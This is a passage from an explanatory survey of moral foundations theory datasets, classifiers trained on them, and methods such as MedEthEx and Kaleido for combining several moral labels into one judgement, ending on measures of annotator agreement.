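Moral foundations theory provides another fixed list of labels, which Forbes and colleagues had already applied to the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101. The main datasets built on the theory contain social media posts, and annotators mark which moral concerns the writer of each post expresses. A post can usually have several labels, like an act in ValuePrism, but ValuePrism's labels are the values that bear on the act.

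### The theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes appear in very different cultures. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, summarise it as four claims:

- Nativism: some moral foundations are innate.
- Cultural learning: people acquire their particular moral values from their culture.
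- Intuitionism: people often make moral judgements quickly and automatically.
- Pluralism: people hold several moral principles, which sometimes conflict.

The theory's proponents accept that it would fail if any of these claims were false. All four claims are about psychology, so a utilitarian could accept them without becoming a value pluralist.

The original theory has five foundations, each with a virtue that people feel they should live up to and a vice that they feel they should avoid.

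| Foundation | Virtue / vice | Problem it may have evolved to solve | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Care / harm | Protecting children | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Fairness / cheating | Benefiting from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Loyalty / betrayal | Forming groups that hold together | Group pride, rage at traitors |
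| Authority | Authority / subversion | Building useful relationships within a hierarchy | Respect, fear |
| Purity, or sanctity | Purity / degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Disgust |

Many things besides these original problems now trigger the foundations. For example, baby seals can trigger care, and a broken vending machine can trigger fairness.

In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and other psychologists split fairness into two foundations. Equality is concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality is concern that people get what their effort or talent deserves. Paying two workers the same when one puts in twice as much effort fits equality but conflicts with proportionality. A single fairness label would hide this conflict, just as Schwartz's "security" can hide the conflict in the robbery case.

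### The Twitter corpus

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics. They chose some topics associated with the political left or right, and others that interested both sides or neither. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet. Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators in total, but *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports 23.

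The 11 labels are the five virtues, the five vices and "non-moral". Virtues and vices have separate labels because people often express one without the other. For example, "We must end suffering" is about harm, while "We must provide kindness and compassion" is about care. A tweet keeps every label that at least half of its annotators chose, so two votes out of four are enough. This matters most for the tweets about the 2016 US election, most of which had four annotators. An even number of annotators voted on 2,979 of the moral labels in that set, and 61% of those votes were ties.

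Moral language was too rare for random sampling, even on these topics. Hoover and colleagues therefore started with short lists of seed words for each virtue and vice, and used word embeddings, which represent the meaning of a word as a list of numbers. The moral loading of a tweet $t$ on a virtue or vice $f$ is the similarity between the average embedding of the tweet's words and that of the seed words:

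$$\text{loading}(t,f) = \cos(\bar{w}_t, \bar{w}_f).$$

For each topic, they took the 500 tweets with the highest loading on each of the ten virtues and vices, added 500 tweets with loadings near zero, and removed duplicates.

Selecting tweets this way gives a classifier more moral examples to learn from. But because every virtue and vice had the same quota, the corpus can't show how common moral language is on Twitter, or how common one foundation is compared with another. The selection also favours tweets whose vocabulary resembles the seed words, so the corpus probably contains too few tweets that make a moral point indirectly.

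The results still vary widely by topic. The counts below are from *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023), which reused the corpus.

| Topic | How Hoover and colleagues found the tweets | Most common moral label | Non-moral tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | Hashtags | Harm (735) | 39% |
| Black Lives Matter | Hashtags | Harm (1,037) | 30% |
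| Baltimore protests | Tweets from cities with protests over the death of Freddie Gray | Betrayal (621) | 68% |
| 2016 US election | Followers of two candidates and three newspapers | Cheating (620) | 47% |
| Hurricane Sandy | Hashtags | Care (992) | 29% |
| #MeToo | Mentions of accounts linked to prominent allegations of sexual misconduct | Degradation (941) | 32% |
| Hate speech | Words from a list of hateful terms | Harm (138) | About 90% |

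Most of the Hurricane Sandy column in the original paper seems to have slipped down by one row. The paper gives 971 tweets for betrayal and none for subversion, while Liscio and colleagues count 146 for betrayal, 451 for subversion and 992 for care. Their counts of moral labels match the original exactly for five of the other six topics. The same slip probably explains why Hoover and colleagues report that about 14% of the Sandy tweets concern degradation, when the later count gives 2%.

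### The Reddit corpus

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022; revised 2026) contains 16,123 labelled comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities). The comments are grouped into US politics, French politics and everyday life. The everyday life group includes comments from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where users judge who was wrong in a conflict, which is also a source for the ETHICS and SCRUPLES datasets.

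The annotation scheme follows the newer version of the theory, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. It also adds thin morality, a label for moral approval or condemnation that isn't tied to a particular foundation, such as calling someone "a good guy". Annotators could use this label only if none of the six foundations applied. They recorded whether the moral concern was explicit and how confident they were. Unlike the Twitter corpus, this one doesn't separate virtues from vices, so praise for a loyal friend and anger at a disloyal one both receive the label "loyalty".

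Trager and colleagues also sampled by moral loading, but less aggressively. In each group, half the comments came from the top 5% by loading and half from the rest. The final corpus is 63% non-moral. For US politics and everyday life, they took only comments that other users had voted up to a Reddit score of at least 10, which probably leaves out many opinions that were unpopular in their own subreddit. The comments on French politics had to mention a presidential candidate and are all in English, so they mostly show how people discussed the 2017 election outside French-language debate.

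### How well classifiers learn the labels

Researchers usually measure a classifier with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the classifier's positive labels that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Hoover and colleagues' best classifier, a small neural network, had an F1 score of 0.80 for detecting moral content in tweets. It did worse at identifying the specific foundation, with scores from 0.70 for fairness to 0.41 for purity.

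For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an early Google language model, on the labelled comments. They compared it with Llama 3, a newer and much larger model.

| Label | Comments with the label | F1, fine-tuned BERT | F1, fine-tuned Llama 3 | F1, Llama 3 without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2,032 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Equality | 1,325 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
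| Proportionality | 983 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Loyalty | 598 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Authority | 1,047 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Purity | 323 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Trager and colleagues found that two language models with about 8 billion parameters each did worse on this task than fine-tuned classifiers like BERT. They conclude that language models still lag behind such classifiers, but their results aren't evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

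The number of examples explains only part of the differences in BERT's scores between labels. BERT does better on purity than on proportionality, although purity has a third as many comments. This may be because purity has a distinctive vocabulary, with words like "sin" and "disgusting", whereas a comment about what someone deserves can use almost any words. The annotators also often disagreed, which limits how high any score can go.

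BERT's performance also depends on the group of comments. Its F1 for care is 0.72 on everyday life, where 22% of comments express care, but 0.43 on French politics, where 5% do. For authority, its F1 is 0.51 on US politics and 0.20 on French politics.

### Transfer between the corpora

A classifier that had learned to recognise care in general should find it on both Twitter and Reddit. Trager and colleagues checked this by training BERT on one corpus and testing it on the other. They first cut the Twitter corpus down to the same number of examples per label as the Reddit corpus, so a difference in size can't explain the results.

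| Label | Twitter to Twitter | Reddit to Twitter | Reddit to Reddit | Twitter to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.58 (equality), 0.37 (proportionality) | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Trager and colleagues call the results encouraging because some of what the models learned transfers, but the losses are large. Fairness drops the most, from 0.82 to 0.35, partly because the corpora define it differently. To compare the corpora, they counted a tweet as fairness if the Reddit model predicted either equality or proportionality.

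These errors can distort counts of moral language. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out that such counts need to be checked separately, because a classification score doesn't show whether they are accurate. The number of texts a classifier labels, divided by the true number, equals its recall divided by its precision, $R/P$. For fairness, the model trained on Reddit has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.23 on tweets, so its count would be about 30% of the true number. For authority, the model trained on Twitter has a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.44 on Reddit, so its count would be nearly twice the true number. A researcher comparing the two platforms with either model could find a difference that doesn't exist.

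### Why topic matters

The same words can have different moral meanings in different debates. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Freddie Gray, a Black man whose death in police custody led to the Baltimore protests. His name probably has a very different moral significance in tweets supporting Black Lives Matter than in tweets tagged All Lives Matter. A classifier trained on one set of tweets could learn to associate his name with a moral foundation that it doesn't signal in the other.

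Liscio and colleagues measured this effect across the seven Twitter topics. They trained one BERT classifier per topic, first on the other six topics and then on its own. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. They added up these contributions to score each word's influence on each label in each topic.

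To compare topics $A$ and $B$ on a label $k$, they took the $n$ words that appear in both lists and calculated the distance between the two sets of influences, $i_{A,k}$ and $i_{B,k}$. They then combined the distances for all ten virtues and vices:

$$m_k(A,B) = \frac{\lVert i_{A,k} - i_{B,k} \rVert}{n}, \qquad d(A,B) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_k(A,B)^2}.$$

The distance $d$ correlated strongly with how well a classifier trained for one topic performed on another. So classifiers transfer badly when the words that signal each foundation differ between topics. Liscio and colleagues divided by $n$ to make topics with more words in common count as closer, so the measure partly reflects shared vocabulary. They also asked 159 crowdworkers to judge which word lists were most alike. The workers' agreement with the calculated distances was similar across topics but varied between moral labels.

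Training a classifier on more varied text helps. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, trained one on tweets, Reddit comments and news articles together. It outperformed moral dictionaries, which count words from a fixed list. These dictionaries can be crude. One links "father" to authority and "mother" to care, and another labelled a 140-word post as about authority because the post contained "refuse".

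Nguyen and colleagues also changed the rule for assigning labels. They kept a foundation if even one annotator had chosen it, whereas Hoover and colleagues required half. Under the looser rule, 31% of tweets are labelled with loyalty or betrayal, compared with at most about 10% under the stricter one. The same annotations can therefore produce very different datasets, and scores based on the two rules aren't directly comparable.

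### Other languages

*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) labels 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with the original five foundations. The topics include animal protection, property prices and a meeting between the Chinese and US leaders. Cao and colleagues expect strict content moderation to make moral language on Weibo more restrained and indirect, especially about politics. A classifier may then have fewer explicit moral words to rely on, and the most heated posts may be missing.

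Three annotators labelled each post and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They often gave a post several labels, but Cao and colleagues kept only the most significant. The published counts for the five foundations and "non-moral" add up to 25,671, the number of posts, so each post seems to have only one label even though the theory behind the labels is pluralist. A post that appeals to both loyalty and care can therefore have the same label as one that appeals only to loyalty.

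*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, English, Italian and Persian, taken mostly from existing collections of hate speech. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three labels, ranked by importance, and highlighted the words that justified each one. For example, one annotator labelled a tweet as "cheating" for its complaint that an allegation is now enough to ruin someone, and as "degradation" for calling liberals mentally ill. Readers can use the highlighting to check each label, much as they can use the explanations in ValuePrism. However, only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, so the labels in the other languages reflect one person's reading.

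GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 detected the hate speech fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.84. Their scores for the moral labels rarely exceeded 0.35 and were never above 0.44, even though a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the annotator's labels. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) extends the approach to Brazilian Portuguese comments from Instagram and has two specialists highlight the words that justify each label.

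### Detecting moral language and recognising moral acts

In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to build CHARM, the newest detector. They trained it on part of the Twitter, Reddit and news data, and on the highlighted words and hate speech labels from MFTCXplain. They also gave it scores from a rival psychological theory that explains morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

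Fu and Rizoiu compared CHARM with Mformer, the classifier by Nguyen and colleagues, and with two systems that received instructions but no training on moral foundations. These were Qwen, a general-purpose language model with 32 billion parameters, and MoVa, a method for prompting a language model to judge all the foundations together. The table gives their F1 scores on two of the corpora and on two datasets that none of the systems had trained on.

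| System | Tweets | Reddit comments | Rules of thumb | Short descriptions of wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM (trained) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Mformer (trained) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| MoVa (prompted) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Qwen (prompted) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The trained systems are much better at labelling posts, but Qwen is the best at labelling acts. Psychologists wrote the descriptions in the last column, each about an act that violates a particular foundation. One describes a politician who spends federal tax money on an extension to his home. The description contains no moral judgement, so a system has to recognise what is wrong with the act itself. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that training on opinionated posts and news may prepare a model poorly for such cases. The results suggest that detecting moral language and recognising what matters about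 an act are different skills, though the evidence is modest because there are only 132 descriptions and the systems differ in size as well as training.

The annotation instructions make the same distinction. Hoover and colleagues told their annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals in the text and to avoid guessing what the writer meant. They discuss the tweet "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible". A secular liberal might write this out of concern for women's rights, which would come under fairness, while a conservative Christian might be concerned about purity. The right label depends on the writer's concern, and neither label would settle which considerations bear on abortion. Hoover and colleagues also note that people may express moral values insincerely, so the labels may describe only the values a writer wants to display.

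The white lie from earlier shows how much the two kinds of label can differ. The posts below are invented, and their labels follow Hoover and colleagues' instructions, which list honesty under fairness.

| Post about the same lie | Label for the post | ValuePrism's labels for the act |
|---|---|---|
| "I told Ana I loved her poem." | Non-moral | Honesty opposes; friend's well-being supports |
| "It was dishonest to tell Ana you loved her poem." | Cheating | The same |
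| "It was kind to tell Ana you loved her poem." | Care | The same |

This causes three problems for anyone who uses the corpora as machine ethics data. First, "non-moral" describes the writer's language and doesn't mean that the act is morally neutral. About 90% of the tweets in the hate speech set have this label, although many of them contain slurs. A model that learned to treat non-moral posts as harmless would treat those tweets as harmless too.

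Virtue and vice labels also can't be read as positive or negative judgements of an action, because these corpora don't record which action a post is about. In MFTCXplain, the label "harm" applies both to a post that condemns harm, "No one should suffer just because they're different", and to a tweet that encourages it by telling supporters of gun control to hurt themselves.

A post usually contains only the considerations its writer chose to mention. Someone defending the white lie may say nothing about honesty, so a missing label doesn't show that honesty is irrelevant. Fu and Rizoiu warn that their system's predictions are not objective judgements of morality.

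Combining many posts about an act can bring the labels closer to describing the act itself. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a Reddit story about a man who invited his atheist friends to his wedding party but not to the Catholic ceremony. Of the people who commented with a verdict, 397 thought he had done nothing wrong and 471 thought he had. By Mformer's labels, the odds of a comment defending him were 1.6 times as high if it expressed care, often on the grounds that he was trying to spare his friends a long service. Comments that expressed fairness were more likely to condemn him, on the grounds that he should have given every guest the same choice.

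Together, the comments suggest that care supports what he did and fairness opposes it. This resembles an entry in ValuePrism, but the labels come from what hundreds of people said about a real case instead of from GPT-4. The method only works for acts that many people have discussed, and it depends on a classifier to find the foundations in their comments.

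## How can several labels be combined into one judgement?

ValuePrism labels honesty as opposing the white lie and the friend's well-being as supporting it. Someone deciding whether to tell the friend the truth still has to work out which matters more in this case. Philosophers disagreed about how to weigh such values long before anyone built a dataset, particularly about whether any general rule could settle the question.

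### Ross's duties

Ross's seven pro tanto duties include keeping promises, doing good (beneficence) and avoiding harm (non-maleficence). What a person should actually do depends on all the duties that apply.

1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. If your mother suddenly needs to go to hospital, you should break the promise, though you then owe your friend an apology. If she only needs a lift to the food bank where she volunteers, the answer is much less clear. A ranking that always put helping people above keeping promises would treat the two cases alike.

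In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross rejects one possible formula, which is to do whatever produces the most good. He imagines choosing between keeping a promise and helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, when both would do equal good. He would keep the promise without hesitation, so a promise must have some weight beyond the good that keeping it does.

Ross thought some duties are usually more binding than others, but he saw no general rules for estimating how binding each one is in a particular case. He held that a person has to study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" (quoted in *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*) about which duty is strongest.

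Jonathan Dancy argues in *More Right than Wrong* that Ross never makes sense of how pro tanto duties relate to what a person should do overall. Dancy would drop the separate idea of an overall duty and ask only what we have most duty to do, which is a matter of degree.

### Learning a principle from experts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, accepted Ross's view that there are several duties but not his reliance on intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that people could justify almost anything by claiming that the duty supporting it is the most important.

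Anderson and colleagues' first program, Jeremy, was utilitarian. For each person an action affected, it multiplied the expected pleasure, from −2 to +2, by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues rejected this approach because it could permit killing one person to save five.

Their next system, MedEthEx, uses several duties and covers a single medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both options on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and also gives the correct answer. MedEthEx learned from four cases. Their scores are listed below in the order non-maleficence, beneficence,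 autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| Medication that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
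| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because of what his doctor believes is depression | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

In the antibiotic case, accepting the patient's refusal scores −2 in total and trying again to persuade them scores +3. By simple addition, the doctor should try again. But the ethicist says the doctor should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

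Giving the duties different weights doesn't solve the problem. Let $w_N$, $w_B$ and $w_A$ be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. To get the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases right, they would have to satisfy

$$3w_A > 4(w_N + w_B) \quad \text{and} \quad 2(w_N + w_B) > 2w_A.$$

No set of positive weights can satisfy both cases, because the antibiotic case requires autonomy to weigh more than four-thirds as much as the other two duties combined, while the chemotherapy case requires it to weigh less than those two combined.

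Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for if-then rules that fit every correct answer and no incorrect one. The rules compare two actions by their difference $\Delta$ on each duty. MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to the other if at least one of these conditions holds:

- $\Delta_A \geq 3$
- $\Delta_N \geq -1$, $\Delta_B \geq -3$ and $\Delta_A \geq -1$
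- $\Delta_N \geq 1$ and $\Delta_A \geq -2$
- $\Delta_B \geq 3$ and $\Delta_A \geq -2$

For the antibiotic, accepting the refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, so it meets the first condition even though it scores 4 points lower on each of the other duties. For the chemotherapy, trying again scores 2 points higher on non-maleficence and 2 points lower on autonomy, which meets the third condition. The conditions mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and would either lead to some harm or forgo a large benefit.

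The dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of scores, and the principle learned from four of them also covers the other 14. Doctors and philosophers can read the principle and argue with it, which is an advantage. But an ethicist could have judged all 18 directly, and much of the moral judgement goes into the scoring, where someone has to decide, for example, that a refusal based on religion is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can learn only where experts agree.

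Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* describes a more general system that also infers principles from cases. Each clause of a principle can be traced to the cases that produced it, so the system can cite those cases to justify an action.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* opposes the whole approach and argues that a machine may need only the duty to bring about enough expected welfare. It also argues that the Andersons beg the question by assuming that moral rules need the exceptions Ross's duties allow. The objection has some force because MedEthEx learned from ethicists who already believed that autonomy can outweigh a patient's life. Its principle therefore describes their view and gives a utilitarian no new reason to accept it.

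### Kaleido's weighted sum

Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido to list considerations, but Sorensen and colleagues also give a simple formula for turning its list into a judgement of an action $a$:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a).$$

Here $R(v \mid a)$ is the relevance of a value, right or duty $v$, and $V(v \mid a)$ is its valence, given as probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either". The figures below for the white lie are invented to illustrate the formula.

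| | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Sum of relevance × valence | | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.154 |
| Sum divided by total relevance (1.7) | | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

Sorensen and colleagues don't state how they scale the sums, but they measure the entropy of the result, which requires probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest way to get these is to divide each sum by the total relevance.

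Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. The white lie has a high entropy of 0.93 because the cases for and against it are almost equally strong. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that high entropy marks situations where the verdict depends on which value a person puts first.

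Users can also give a value zero weight. Without honesty, the result for the lie is 0.90 for "supports", 0.02 for "opposes" and 0.08 for "either", and the entropy falls to 0.38. Comparing this with the original result shows how much the verdict depends on honesty. But zero weight treats honesty as if it didn't matter. For Ross, an outweighed duty still counts, which is why you owe your friend an apology for the missed lunch.

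The formula's main weakness is that it doesn't measure how much a consideration matters. Relevance is the model's probability that a label is relevant, and valence is its probability that the label supports or opposes the action. Suppose a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and Kaleido assigns a probability of 1 both to honesty opposing a lie and to your friend's life supporting it. The formula would return a tie, although most people would find the choice easy. The scores in MedEthEx, by contrast, distinguish a severe harm from a slight one.

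### Double counting

A sum counts a consideration more than once if several labels describe it, as in the robbery entry. Suppose the list for the white lie also included a duty to tell the truth, with the same figures as honesty. The result would change from a near tie to 0.59 for "opposes" and 0.31 for "supports", even though the duty adds no new reason against the lie.

This happens in Kaleido's real output. In their example of biking to work instead of driving, Sorensen and colleagues show eight labels. Three are about the environment (a value, a right and a duty), and two are about health. All eight have a relevance between 0.98 and 1.00, so the formula does little more than count them. Keeping one label for the environment and one for health gives a noticeably different result:

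| Labels for biking to work | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| After removing the three repeats | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Biking is still favoured here, but in a closer case the repeated labels could change the verdict. Kaleido's similarity filter doesn't remove them because they are of different types.

Repeated labels for the same concern may sometimes be a rough sign of its importance, since a serious concern may appear as a value, a right and a duty. But the number of labels also depends on how many names the concern has.

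Comparing labels across all three types would be a better remedy, though it could also remove considerations that are related but distinct. Ross reduced duties to basic ones. He thought the duty to obey the law, for example, combines gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise to obey, and the good that laws do. A list that included this duty alongside its three parts would count the same reasons twice.

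MedEthEx's duties also overlap. In the chemotherapy case, dying sooner counts as a harm and missing out on a longer life as a loss of benefit. The overlap matters less in MedEthEx because its learned rules don't add the scores together.

### Reasons that change direction

Dancy also defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an action in one situation can count against it in another, or not count at all. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a bully's enjoyment of someone's pain makes the bullying worse. Lying is usually wrong, but it may not be wrong at all in a card game based on bluffing. If Dancy is right, no value can have the same weight in every situation, or even always count in the same direction.

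Kaleido avoids the simplest version of this objection because it sets relevance and valence separately for each situation. For example, it marks safety as supporting honking ten times at a driver who cuts in, but as opposing driving at a road's maximum speed. But this doesn't show that Kaleido can handle Dancy's cases, because safety is good in both situations and only the action's effect on it differs. The bully is a harder test because Kaleido would have to label the enjoyment itself as counting against the act.

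MedEthEx is more vulnerable to the objection. Its learning method assumes that a preferable action stays preferable when its advantage on any duty grows. The Andersons could reply that experts score duties rather than raw features, so a bully's pleasure would add nothing to the beneficence score. This is a good reply, but it requires the experts to decide how context matters before the system starts.

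### Values with no common scale

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* raises this problem for product design, where making a product more environmentally friendly may not make up for harm to people's health. Kaleido's formula always allows such compensation, since any label can offset any other.

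This assumption can be tested by slightly improving one side. In the white lie example, raising the relevance of the friend's well-being from 0.80 to 0.82 changes the result from slightly against the lie to slightly in favour. If honesty and kindness were evenly balanced on one scale, such a small change should decide the question. But many people who are torn about the lie would remain just as torn if it spared the friend slightly more pain, which suggests that the two values are not balanced in this way.

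A common reply is that people can compare things without a common unit. Ross believed that we can often tell which duty is stronger, even though he had no scale for measuring them. A system could also withhold a verdict when entropy is high. This would avoid false precision, but it wouldn't distinguish evenly matched values from values that can't be compared.

Another reply is to set thresholds. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes moral obligations as minimum levels for values. A value can't be traded for anything else below its minimum, though trade-offs may be acceptable above it. MedEthEx's first condition has a similar effect, since a fully autonomous refusal prevails however much harm will follow. Kaleido's sum has no such limit, so enough minor labels in favour could outweigh any objection.

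### How people trade off moral values

These objections concern whether values should be weighed against each other. Standard trolley problems are poorly suited to testing whether people actually weigh them. *Robots in the moral loop* points out that such experiments often reduce a conflict to yes or no, which hides any finer trade-offs.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, designed a dilemma that allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose to kill fewer civilians, and each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers.

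In the study, 1,745 American adults judged 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers of lives at stake. Each participant judged all 21 versions twice. In one set, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues found that 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. These compromises were rarely mistakes, since about 85% of those who compromised in a set did so at least three times. Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

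Participants' choices were highly consistent. Guzmán and colleagues counted contradictions, in which some of a person's choices imply that outcome A is more right than outcome B and others imply the reverse. One set could contain up to 152 contradictions. The median was zero for real participants, compared with 61 for simulated participants who chose at random and 45 for simulated participants whose answers were drawn from what real participants had chosen in the same version. When neither civilians nor soldiers were willing, 71% of participants had no contradictions, as did 59% of those who compromised.

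To describe the average judgements, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function that scores how right an outcome is when $c$ civilians are spared and $s$ soldiers are saved:

$$v(c,s) = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

The weight on civilians, $\alpha$, was 0.61 when neither group was willing. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. These shifts fit a mild form of holism, in which context changes how much a consideration matters but not its direction.

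The other parameter, $\sigma$, was close to 2, which makes the function approximately $\sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$. The square roots mean that each additional life saved in a group adds a little less than the one before. The table compares this function with a plain weighted sum, $\alpha c + (1-\alpha)s$, on the original dilemma with $\alpha = 0.61$.

| Outcome, in millions of lives | Function with square roots | Weighted sum |
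|---|---|---|
| 4 civilians spared, 0 soldiers saved | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 2 civilians spared, 3 soldiers saved | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| 0 civilians spared, 6 soldiers saved | 1.53 | 2.34 |

The function with square roots favours the compromise, while the weighted sum favours sparing every civilian. Guzmán and colleagues note that a linear function like this sum leads only to extreme choices. The result therefore supports the idea that people weigh moral considerations, but not that they simply add them up. Kaleido's formula has no term for how far an action satisfies each value, so it can't represent this pattern.

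The psychologist Joshua Greene had argued that a strong emotional alarm against harming innocent people can't be weighed against other concerns. In response to the study, he said that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. Both sides accept that people can make compromises, but they disagree about the mental process behind the judgements.

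The study is weaker evidence about conflicts between values such as honesty and kindness, because both sides of its war dilemma consist of human lives, which are unusually easy to compare on one scale. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* adds that real situations don't present people with such explicit trade-offs.

*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested comparisons between less similar values. In its first study, 75 students in the UK made 160 quick choices between short phrases that expressed different moral foundations, such as "Treat everyone equally" and "Put family before yourself". They chose care in 70% of the pairs that included it, fairness in 57%, loyalty in 46%, purity in 39% and authority in 37%. They also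 took slightly longer when they valued the two foundations about equally, as one would expect if they were comparing them. But the task required an answer every time, so it couldn't show whether any participant found two values impossible to compare.

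## How far do annotators agree, and whose values do the labels record?

If two annotators label the same text differently, the verdict from a weighted sum, a learned rule or any other method of combining labels can depend on whose labels the researchers use. So it matters how often annotators agree and who they were.

### Agreement on a rare label

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer, is a poor guide when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 tweets and mark the ones that express purity. Both mark the same 10 tweets, each marks 20 more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 950. They agree on 960 tweets, or 96%, but for 950 of those they agree only that the label doesn't apply.

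Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned the label at random, each at their usual rate. Each annotator in the example marks 30 tweets, or 3%, so $P_e = 0.03^2 + 0.97^2 \approx 0.942$ and kappa is about 0.31. For a rare label, kappa is close to a more intuitive figure, the share of one annotator's labels that the other also assigned, which is 10 out of 30 here.

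PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets $P_e$ to 0.5, the chance level for two annotators who use "yes" and "no" equally often:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2P_o - 1.$$

The same two annotators now score 0.92. The measures give the same result when both annotators apply a label to half the texts, and they differ more as the label gets rarer.

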